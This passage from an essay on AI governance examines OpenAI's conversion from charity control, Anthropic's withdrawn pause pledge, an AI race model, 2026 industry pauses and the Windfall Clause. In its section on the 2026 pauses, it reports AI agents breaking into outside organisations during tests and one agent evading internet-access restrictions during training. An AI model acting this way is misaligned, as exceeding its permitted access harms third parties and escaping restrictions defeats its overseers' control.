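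Everyone else on the charity's board, including Altman, also became a director of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends this as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and promises that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. Hedley and his co-authors objected that the charity's power to dismiss the company's directors means little when the charity's board members would be dismissing themselves. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

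When the restructuring closed, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and current and former staff and other investors 47 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's shares were worth around $135 billion. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 now covers AGI, which its old contract had excluded.

### The lawsuit and the next investors

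Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024 to stop the conversion, accusing OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity. He wanted a judge to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Musk said he would appeal.

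Musk was a poor advocate for charitable ownership. In 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit OpenAI or merging it into Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI said it had filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, described the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit". OpenAI then delayed the sale, and in November Brockman said he thought it would be ready in 2027. Meanwhile the company needs private money, and Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that it will burn another $40 billion in 2027.

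The foundation valued its stake at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, adds that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026.

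The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since the restructuring. In March 2026 new investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including their money, which gave them about 14 per cent of the company. If the foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell from 26 per cent to about 22. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI took another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which the company had not confirmed at the time. At that valuation, 22 per cent is worth about $275 billion.

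### What the cap would be worth now

Suppose the investor who put in $10 million in 2019 still owns 0.2 per cent of OpenAI. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, her stake is worth $2.5 billion. Under the cap she could have kept $1 billion and the charity would have received the other $1.5 billion, but now she keeps the full $2.5 billion.

A 100-fold cap would not have affected Microsoft, because 100 times its $13 billion investment is more than all of OpenAI is worth. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, but it has never published the full terms, so outsiders cannot say exactly what the charity gave up.

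If the caps together had let investors and staff collect a hypothetical $1 trillion, the charity would have received 2 per cent under the old terms until the others reached that limit, and everything after it. Under the new terms, it receives 22 per cent throughout.

| Total value paid out | Charity's share under the old terms | Charity's share under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $110 billion |
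| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $275 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

On these assumptions, the new terms are better for the charity until the total reaches about $1.28 trillion. Above that, the old terms are better by a quickly growing margin. The change therefore leaves the charity worse off if OpenAI builds the kind of machine the founders designed the cap for, rather than becoming an ordinary success.

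The table leaves out a warrant that will give the foundation an undisclosed number of extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Hedley and his co-authors worried that the warrant would tempt the foundation to favour speed when it should be cautious. Their concern is fair, but the old terms created a similar temptation, since the charity's largest gains also depended on enormous profits.

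### Did control follow capital?

The left reading of this history is that control passed to the people who supplied the money and the skilled labour, whatever the charter said. Lovely comes closest to this reading in his comments on the fundraising. Two other critics make arguments that apply to OpenAI, although neither was writing about its conversion. Demarty argued that financial markets constrain even well-meaning billionaires, and the World Socialist Web Site warned that a government with shares in AI companies would want their value to rise. The foundation is now in that position. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents this as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the better the company does, the more the foundation can give away.

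OpenAI's fundraising supports this reading. A single funding round in March 2026 raised more than 900 times the total OpenAI had ever received in donations. A charity that needs that much money has to offer investors terms they will accept.

The campaigners' evidence also supports the left's case. They argued that OpenAI could not be trusted without its safeguards because it had rushed safety tests to meet a release date, broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to the team working on controlling AGI, and pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. All of this happened while the charity had full legal control, so commercial pressure was shaping OpenAI's conduct well before investors had ordinary shares.

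Investors do not always get their way, however. Two elected officials used charity law to change the December 2024 plan, and investors still put in their money. Lawfare describes OpenAI's original status as, in effect, a deal with the two states, which gave them a claim on the company that they do not have on Google. This outcome supports the reformers' case. It also suggests that investors cared most about removing the profit cap, since they got rid of it entirely but accepted a veto over safety.

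The crisis of November 2023 also poses a problem for socialists. If engineers can defeat an owner by threatening to join Microsoft, they could do the same to a government that had nationalised only OpenAI. Public ownership would be more secure if it covered the whole industry, or if every company had to follow the same rules and staff had less to gain by leaving.

The campaign is evidence against the premise that safety advocates and AI companies are allies. Altman had sided with safety advocates in 2023, but when he tried to remove his company from its charity's control, many of the people who most feared AGI asked the state to stop him.

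### A different private owner

The signatories said in a footnote that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard. Their main legal argument, that a charity's directors may not trade away its purpose for money, was not an objection to private property in general. OpenAI's charity is supposed to benefit humanity, but humanity has no vote in it, and the directors choose their own successors.

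Two of the six protections went further than the others in restricting investors, and the signatories lost both outright. One was a profit cap, which limits what anyone can earn by owning capital. The other reserved AGI for the charity, which would have kept OpenAI's most valuable product out of investors' hands. The signatories noted that the charity might even have transferred control of AGI to a government.

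The second letter, from May 2025, concentrated on the legal duty to the mission and gave the profit cap and the charity's claim to AGI a lower priority than before. It warned that dropping them could move extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors, but it did not argue the point. A left critic could see this as a habit of safety advocates, who press for control and leave ownership for later. There was also a practical reason, since an attorney general's job includes enforcing a charity's duties but not redistributing the profits of AI.

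Socialists still had reason to support the campaign, because a charity that governed AGI could have handed it to a public body without buying anyone out. At November's reported price, a government would have to pay about $975 billion for the shares the foundation does not own, or take them without payment, as the World Socialist Web Site recommends.

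## Anthropic's pause pledge and the pressure of competition

OpenAI's founders relied on a charity's legal control to protect their safety mission, while Anthropic relied on a written promise, made in September 2023, to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, saying it was no use for one company to slow down while its rivals carried on. Marxists would say that competition left it no choice. Yet by the end of 2026, without being forced to by law, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work.

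### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for preventing catastrophes, by which it meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where deadlier organisms require stricter containment. Anthropic put its own chatbot at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it made a catastrophic attack substantially easier than search engines and textbooks already did. Anthropic would then have to protect the model from theft and show that expert testers could not get dangerous help from it.

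Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger before the model was actually dangerous. If a model triggered the level 3 tests and the level 3 protections were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

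Anthropic originally wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards global catastrophe, and even then it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

The pause commitment lasted until early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, but Anthropic had qualified it before then. A footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. That month the company switched on its level 3 protections, after changing the standard so that they no longer had to prevent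 theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the models. Anthropic said that so few people could carry out such a theft that the change hardly affected the risk. It may have been right, but the policy does not bind Anthropic tightly if the company can rewrite a safety standard just before it has to meet it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, which are more demanding, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The table shows what Anthropic promised to do if it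 could not demonstrate that such a model was safe enough.

| Situation | Policy of 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | Pause | Delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own are as good |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

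Safety advocates worry most about the last situation, and competition makes it likely. Anthropic's leaders could then go ahead on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. If that argument were a major factor in their decision, they would need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on the policy.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a promise to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets and not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, but the point of the 2023 promise was to limit Anthropic's freedom not to pause.

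Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they had not. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and a slower laboratory trial had not settled whether they would help someone make a weapon. Second, it had hoped that governments would act as the danger grew, but politicians had become more interested in growth and in beating foreign competitors. Third, no single company could provide some of the protections that future models might need. The research institute RAND had judged the highest grade of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

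Only part of this explanation concerns the market, since a public laboratory would also struggle with ambiguous tests and Chinese or Russian hackers. But in the policy itself Anthropic gives most weight to a collective action problem. If one developer stops and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, while the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". One of its executives told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats.

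Anthropic can point to some influence on its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and some companies installed filters against questions about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Companies can evidently compete on appearing careful as well as on speed. But publishing a policy and installing a filter cost much less than pausing, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

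### Why the baker buys the machine

Marx gave a general explanation of this kind of pressure in the first volume of *Capital*. Krist WM applies it to AI with the story of a small bakery. Sam owns the bakery and employs Jordan, who bakes 100 loaves in a ten-hour day. The bread from the first five hours covers Jordan's wage, and the rest is surplus value, which Sam keeps as profit. Sam then buys a dough mixer, and Jordan bakes 200 loaves a day. Krist WM puts the labour in each loaf at ten minutes before the mixer and five after. The correct figures are six and three, but the error does not affect the argument.

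Marx thought that a product's value depended on the labour normally needed to make it. As long as most bakers need six minutes to make a loaf, the price of bread reflects six minutes of labour. Sam, who needs only three, keeps the difference, which Marx called extra surplus value. To see how this gain appears and disappears, suppose a loaf sells for £2, Jordan earns £100 a day, the mixer costs £40 a day, and flour and rent are free.

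| Situation | Sales per day | Wage | Mixer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a mixer | 100 loaves at £2.00 = £200 | £100 | None | £100 |
| Only Sam has one | 200 loaves at £2.00 = £400 | £100 | £40 | £260 |
| Every baker has one | 200 loaves at £1.20 = £240 | £100 | £40 | £100 |
| One baker still has none | 100 loaves at £1.20 = £120 | £100 | None | £20 |

When Sam alone has a mixer, he makes an extra £160 a day. His rivals see this and buy mixers too. The normal labour in a loaf falls to three minutes, worth £1, and each loaf also has to cover 20p of the mixer's cost, so the price settles at £1.20. Sam goes back to making £100 a day. A baker who refused to buy a mixer now makes £20 a day and could go out of business after one bad month.

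The bakers in the story need not be greedy, since even one who disliked what the mixer did to Jordan's craft would face the same prices as everyone else. Krist WM concludes that no capitalist can simply opt out. That follows if customers care only about price, but a baker whose regulars will pay £2 for her sourdough can ignore the mixer for years. The pressure therefore depends on how easily customers can go elsewhere.

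### From bread to AI

The bakery example is a fairly good fit for companies that buy AI. Butterick argues that employers have strong incentives to cut staff and spend more on AI before their competitors do. He describes a technology company whose shares rose nearly 25 per cent in early 2026 after its head laid off 40 per cent of the employees and credited AI.

It fits the companies that build AI less well. OpenAI still loses money, so it has no surplus to protect yet. The bakery example also explains why Sam must buy a mixer, but not why he would neglect to check that it was safe. Competition discourages such checks because they take time. Suppose a developer's new model will stay ahead of its rivals for 12 weeks and earn an extra $100 million a week during that time. If the developer spends four more weeks on testing while its rivals keep working, it gives up $400 million, a third of the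 gain. If every developer had to spend the same four weeks, the rivals' models would be delayed too, and the leader would still have its 12 weeks.

A company can therefore want a law and still refuse to act alone without being hypocritical. Marx noted in *Capital* that 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood, asked for legislation in 1863 because competition kept them from limiting children's working hours voluntarily. Parliament did limit children's hours in the potteries, and the firms stayed in private hands. This example shows that reform can remove one of competition's worst effects, which weakens the view that AI safety has to wait for socialism.

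### The safety field's own model

Researchers at the centre of the existential-risk field had described the same pressure without drawing on Marx. In "Racing to the Precipice", which the Future of Humanity Institute issued in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

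A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Every team scores 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* stands for enmity. When it is 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The researchers looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by a distance *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, for an expected score of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking gives the higher score when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader will be overtaken if it chooses more safety than that.

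With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 60 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

In the model, extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shorten the lead. If capabilities are drawn at random from some range, the better of two teams leads by a third of that range on average, but the best of five leads by only a sixth. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much safety it must give up to win. The openness that Anthropic now offers in place of its promise may have this drawback, although the model leaves out the benefit of rivals being able to check each other's precautions.

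Anthropic's 2026 policy is close to what the model would predict. The company's promise to be cautious applies only while it has a significant lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that several teams are competing, that all of them will build AI and that the winner gets the prize. A Marxist would ask what produces these conditions and the enmity between teams. In a market, enmity arises because the shareholders of the company that comes second do not share in the winner's profits. If everyone owned the result, investors would care much less about who finished first. OpenAI's founders had something like this in mind when they promised to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead.

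But the model also applies to teams without shareholders, such as two defence ministries, and enmity between Washington and Beijing may well exceed enmity between two companies in San Francisco. The model supports the claim that rivalry is dangerous without showing that private ownership is the main cause of it.

### Whether the race needs capitalism

Garrison Lovely's 2024 essay for Jacobin, which drew on conversations with three dozen people, argued that the dispute between people who fear extinction and people who fear present harms hid a more important one. That dispute, which he called "capitalism versus humanity", was between those who want AI to be profitable and those who want it to be humane. Lovely argued that companies have an enormous incentive to build an AI that could do any job, since it would need no wages and could not join a union. By the time such a system was powerful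 enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and he thought it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange than to shut the system down. This is a better reason than competitive pressure for doubting that a company would stop at the critical moment, because it depends on how much the system would be worth and would apply even to a company without close rivals.

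Some effective altruists replied that states without free markets would also pursue powerful AI. In 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its income on research and development than the United States did. Its safety record was dreadful. A military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax in 1979, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. In China, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities. The philosopher David Chalmers had made much the same point to Lovely in an interview.

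Lovely answered that he was describing the world as it is, in which the leading developers are all corporations. A company can raise its profits by replacing its workers. A government might gain growth and military power from the same technology, but it has more reason to hesitate because it also has to worry about unrest and its own popularity. A Marxist could add that the Soviet Union took risks with weapons because it faced a capitalist rival. Chernobyl is harder to explain that way, since it was a civilian power station with no competitor.

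Some admirers of capitalism agree with Lovely about its speed but count it in capitalism's favour. They point out that anyone who buys chips can keep the income from them, while a planner who spent a fifth of the national income on chips would gain little personally. The remaining disagreement is about how much difference the economic system makes. One of Lovely's critics thought the difference was too small for the economic system to be a useful way of thinking about extinction.

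The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had gone further than Lovely in 2021, when he said that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the remark in August 2026 in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security, and tried to sort the fears into two groups. He blames the technology when an AI system mixes up facts or falls for a simple trick, and the incentives of a capitalist economy when the system's owners take writers' work without paying or leave other people with the energy bill. He imagines an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The same software could let her spend that time with patients, or let her managers give her five times as many patients and fire her four colleagues.

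Some problems are both technical and the result of company choices. Schneier lists flattery among the technological problems, but he also explains that companies choose to train models that please their users. Loss of control is similar. Engineers do not know how to make a powerful system reliably obedient, but companies decide how long to work on that problem before they train the next system. Chiang's remark addresses the companies' decision but not the gap in engineers' knowledge.

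Schneier is a reformer who wants higher taxes on profits, strict competition law, and a legal duty for companies to consider more than their majority shareholders. He also opposes pausing AI research, and thinks China's freely available models show that a pledge to hold back would be futile. Critics who blame capitalism for the harm AI does can therefore disagree about whether to slow its development. His best example of an alternative is Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions trained on licensed data, using public computers and hydropower. It shows that a public body can build AI without taking anyone's work, but because it was never close to the frontier, it doesn't show whether a public body in the lead would be more patient than Anthropic.

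### The pauses of 2026

If no company can opt out of the race, none should have stopped in 2026. Two did, and more than once.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some of the training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | It began to release its next flagship model on 3 September |
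| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks | It released new models in September |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it had better safeguards | It shelved a release planned for October |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the training | Its shares rose |

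Accidents prompted the pauses in August and September. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations. OpenAI described its first pause in a September post, *Path to Astra*. Later that month one of its agents evaded restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused again. Neither company published what these interruptions cost. They do not seem to have deterred investors, since OpenAI reportedly raised money in November at a valuation almost 50% higher than in March.

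Between OpenAI's two pauses, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. As one would expect from the bakery example, Anthropic acted alone on a measure that would barely slow it and asked others to join it on the rest.

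Anthropic went further in November. It first sold shares to the public on the 19th, reaching a value of $2 trillion that day before falling to about $1.3 trillion. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" but gave no figure.

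Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the delay to move more than 100 extra employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no accident had forced the delay.

After the pause pledge, Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent, at $99, according to Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. That added roughly $100 billion to the value of a company worth about $1.3 trillion. One day's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. Investors may have thought that a careful company was less likely to face lawsuits or a ban. They may also have concluded that a model worth delaying must be very powerful, as critics of AI hype would expect. On any of these readings, investors did not punish Anthropic for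 stopping, at least that day.

A six-week pause is compatible with the Marxist argument about competition. Sam can close the bakery for a holiday, but he cannot work without a mixer for years. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, whom he put six to 12 months behind. OpenAI had also shelved a release two months earlier, which may have reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting for Anthropic.

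The pauses therefore refute the claim that competition leaves companies no choice, but competition may still limit how long they can wait. Testing that would require a company to stay behind for a year, at serious cost, while its rivals released better models, and no leading developer has done so.

Amodei seems to hold both views. In the second essay, he writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. His company's policy, which is nine months older, assumes that one developer's choice can achieve little. He reconciles the two by asking for a law. Mathur reports that he wants compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, and regulators who could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. The Staffordshire potters made the same kind of request. It does not fit a simple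 picture of a company that uses safety talk to keep the state away, though such a law would not change the position of Anthropic's shareholders.

The delay has not resolved Anthropic's dispute with safety advocates either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes growing criticism from a community the company once counted as its closest ally. Left critics who treat Anthropic and the safety movement as having the same interests have to explain this dispute.

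Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required him to wait if safeguards were inadequate, but the rules the company adopted in February 2026 allow him to resume if a careless rival is close behind.

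## The Windfall Clause and who owns AI

Anthropic postponed its next model in November 2026, but the delay did not change who would own it. Many Marxists think ownership matters more than when a model is released. They argue that AI companies take what the public has made and sell it back. AI safety researchers have mostly asked who should benefit from AI. Their best-known answer is the Windfall Clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous.

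### Collective work, private product

*Is AI going to kill us all?* (Wittekindt, 2026), a Marxist article for the Revolutionary Communist International, attributes the progress in AI since ChatGPT to ever more data and computing power. To get data, Anthropic scanned millions of printed books and destroyed the copies. Wittekindt calls the models the product of "our collective, historical labour" and argues that a few monopolies have taken this labour without paying for it and now sell it back to the people who did it.

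The argument about commodification has four steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on the work of the people who wrote its training data and rated its answers.
2. The company that trains the model owns it and can exclude anyone who does not pay.
3. The company sells access to the people whose work it used, and to employers who would like to manage without them.
4. The gains from shared knowledge therefore go to the model's owner, although the people who produced the knowledge have a claim on them.

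One objection is that a forum post stays online for anyone to read after a company copies it, whereas villagers could no longer graze their sheep on common land once English landlords had fenced it off. This objection answers the complaint about the text better than the complaint about income. An illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator still loses commissions to a product that her own pictures may have helped to train.

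Another objection is that every product draws on collective knowledge. An engineer who designs a bridge uses Newton's mechanics without paying Newton's heirs. Most socialists would willingly apply the argument to other products too. A reformer who wants only AI companies to pay has to explain why AI is different, perhaps by pointing out that AI models compete with the people whose work they were trained on.

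*Inhuman Power* (2019), a book-length Marxist study of AI by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, takes the argument further. In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview with Justie for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nick Dyer-Witheford said his co-author James Steinhoff thinks AI may become what Marx called a general condition of production, something every business needs, like railways or electricity. Its owners could then charge almost everyone. He added that large companies build their commercial priorities into AI's design. He thought hopes of using digital technology for human freedom were mostly futile unless people were willing to dismantle and expropriate what he called the "AI-industrial complex". He wanted to start with refusal, such as gig workers' strikes and campaigns against surveillance, to win room for collective control later.

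The safety field accepts part of this critique. *Democratising AI* (2023) traces the value of generative AI to training data that took "centuries of human effort" to produce, and treats sharing the profits as compensation for that effort. But compensation is a much smaller demand than ownership, because people can be compensated without gaining any ownership of AI.

### A promise to share extreme profits

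Nick Bostrom first proposed the Windfall Clause, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *windfall clause*, and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI developed it. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) published a short version, *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) followed it with a long report under the same title.

Under the Windfall Clause, a company would commit by binding contract to donate a growing share of its profits once they reached a level no company has yet achieved. The researchers set a rough threshold of 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They measure profits against the world economy because a sum that looks like a windfall today may look modest in 2060.

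The sample rates work like income tax bands, so each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The table applies them to a firm whose profits equal 2 per cent of world output, which is set at $100 trillion to keep the sums simple.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | The firm's profit in this band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 | $100 billion | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent | $900 billion | $9 billion |
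| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | $2,000 billion | $209 billion |

The firm would give away about 10 per cent of its profits. Shared equally among eight billion people, that would be about $26 each a year. A firm ten times as profitable would give away about a third of its profits, or roughly $850 a person. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 per cent of world output that year and would have owed nothing.

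O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. They expect the promise to be cheap for companies, because a company will probably never have to keep it. In their example, a firm has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year for ever. They discount future payments by 10 per cent a year, multiplying by 0.9 for each year, and put the cost today at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.

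The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts judge a gift by what it seemed likely to cost when the directors made it. The researchers compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options seemed reasonable at the time and later earned him more than $5.3 billion.

By this reasoning, directors can most easily justify signing while they think a windfall is unlikely, and O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that "the clock is ticking". Investors have since valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each, so they evidently expect very large profits. The same promise would now cost either company much more than in 2020.

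### Making a giant firm pay

A company that owed hundreds of billions would look for ways to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, pay them to shareholders first, or sell its AI to a firm that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would write the contract to cover subsidiaries, and they note that company law already limits dividends when a firm has debts to pay. Selling the AI would not help the firm either, because the Clause would apply to the proceeds.

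The alignment researcher Jan Leike doubted in 2020 that anyone could close every loophole in the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe posted the critique, with Leike's permission, in *Jan Leike* (Cullen, 2022). Leike imagined a company with profits of $11 trillion a year, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause. If the drafters had a budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. In the McLibel case, two campaigners with about £30,000 defended themselves against McDonald's, which allegedly spent several million dollars. Even that ratio was below a thousand to one. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether the law would withstand that much legal spending.

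His figures are too high for the sample rates. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $11 trillion would owe about $2.3 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on escaping the obligation. It could still outspend the drafters by 230,000 to one. But spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, as a commenter pointed out, and the people expecting the money would also have trillions at stake. O'Keefe wants the contract to name one recipient or a few, so that someone has a strong reason to sue. He also wants it to make the company pay the other side's legal costs. He would turn the promised payments into a financial security as well, which would probably make them easier to enforce.

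The company might also be able to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the Clause could not completely prevent this. They suggest, among other measures, giving the organisation that distributes the money access to any AI the company could use against it in court.

*The Windfall Clause* cited OpenAI's profit cap as a precedent, but OpenAI abolished the cap while it was still losing money, with the consent of two states. A company may find it easier to renegotiate its promise before the windfall than to fight it in court afterwards.

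Someone also has to decide where the money goes. In a forum discussion titled *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, one participant thought it "obviously bad" for a chief executive to direct the donations personally. Another doubted that board supervision would help much, because shareholders elect an ordinary company's board. The report calls for an accountable distributor outside the company. If the winner of the AI race chose how to spend trillions, its rivals would have another reason to hurry.

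### Income without control

The Clause redirects part of a company's income. Shareholders would still own the company, its directors would still decide what to build, and it would still sell its products for profit. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that they "largely avoid discussing who ought to control advanced AI". They suggest that a company could donate shares instead of cash, so that new investors would not prefer companies that had made no such promise, but they specify that the donated shares should carry no votes.

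A left critic will be more troubled by the reasons *The Windfall Clause* gives companies for signing. It suggests that governments may be less likely to expropriate or heavily tax a company that has promised to share its windfall. It also cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one.

One cited precedent is Union Minière, a company in the Belgian Congo that made a fortune from uranium while the atomic bomb was in development. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

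These passages are good evidence that safety researchers have offered companies a way to protect private ownership. OpenAI helped pay for the report, and O'Keefe listed an OpenAI email address in it. But the researchers had to persuade directors, who were unlikely to sign in order to advance socialism. They also say that a contract cannot stop a government from taxing the windfall, and that decisions by democratic governments are often more legitimate than private ones.

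*The Windfall Clause* makes the good argument against relying on taxes alone that a country's taxes mostly benefit its own citizens. Most socialist plans for AI have the same limitation. If the United States nationalised OpenAI, a Kenyan who had rated its model's answers would own no share of it. A Windfall Clause could pay her a small amount.

### When companies no longer need workers

Even a generous payment would leave the recipient dependent on whoever made it. Dyer-Witheford told Justie that the main danger from AI might be powerlessness more than unemployment, and described "a labor force without force". Early capitalism drove people off the land and into factories because it needed their labor. He thought AI might let capital reverse that process over centuries, pushing workers to the margins and then discarding them.

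Some safety researchers fear something similar. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 research agenda, ARCHES, lists the economic displacement of humans among the conditions that could lead to an existential catastrophe. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Krueger, Jan Kulveit and four others explain how people could lose control without any machine rebelling.

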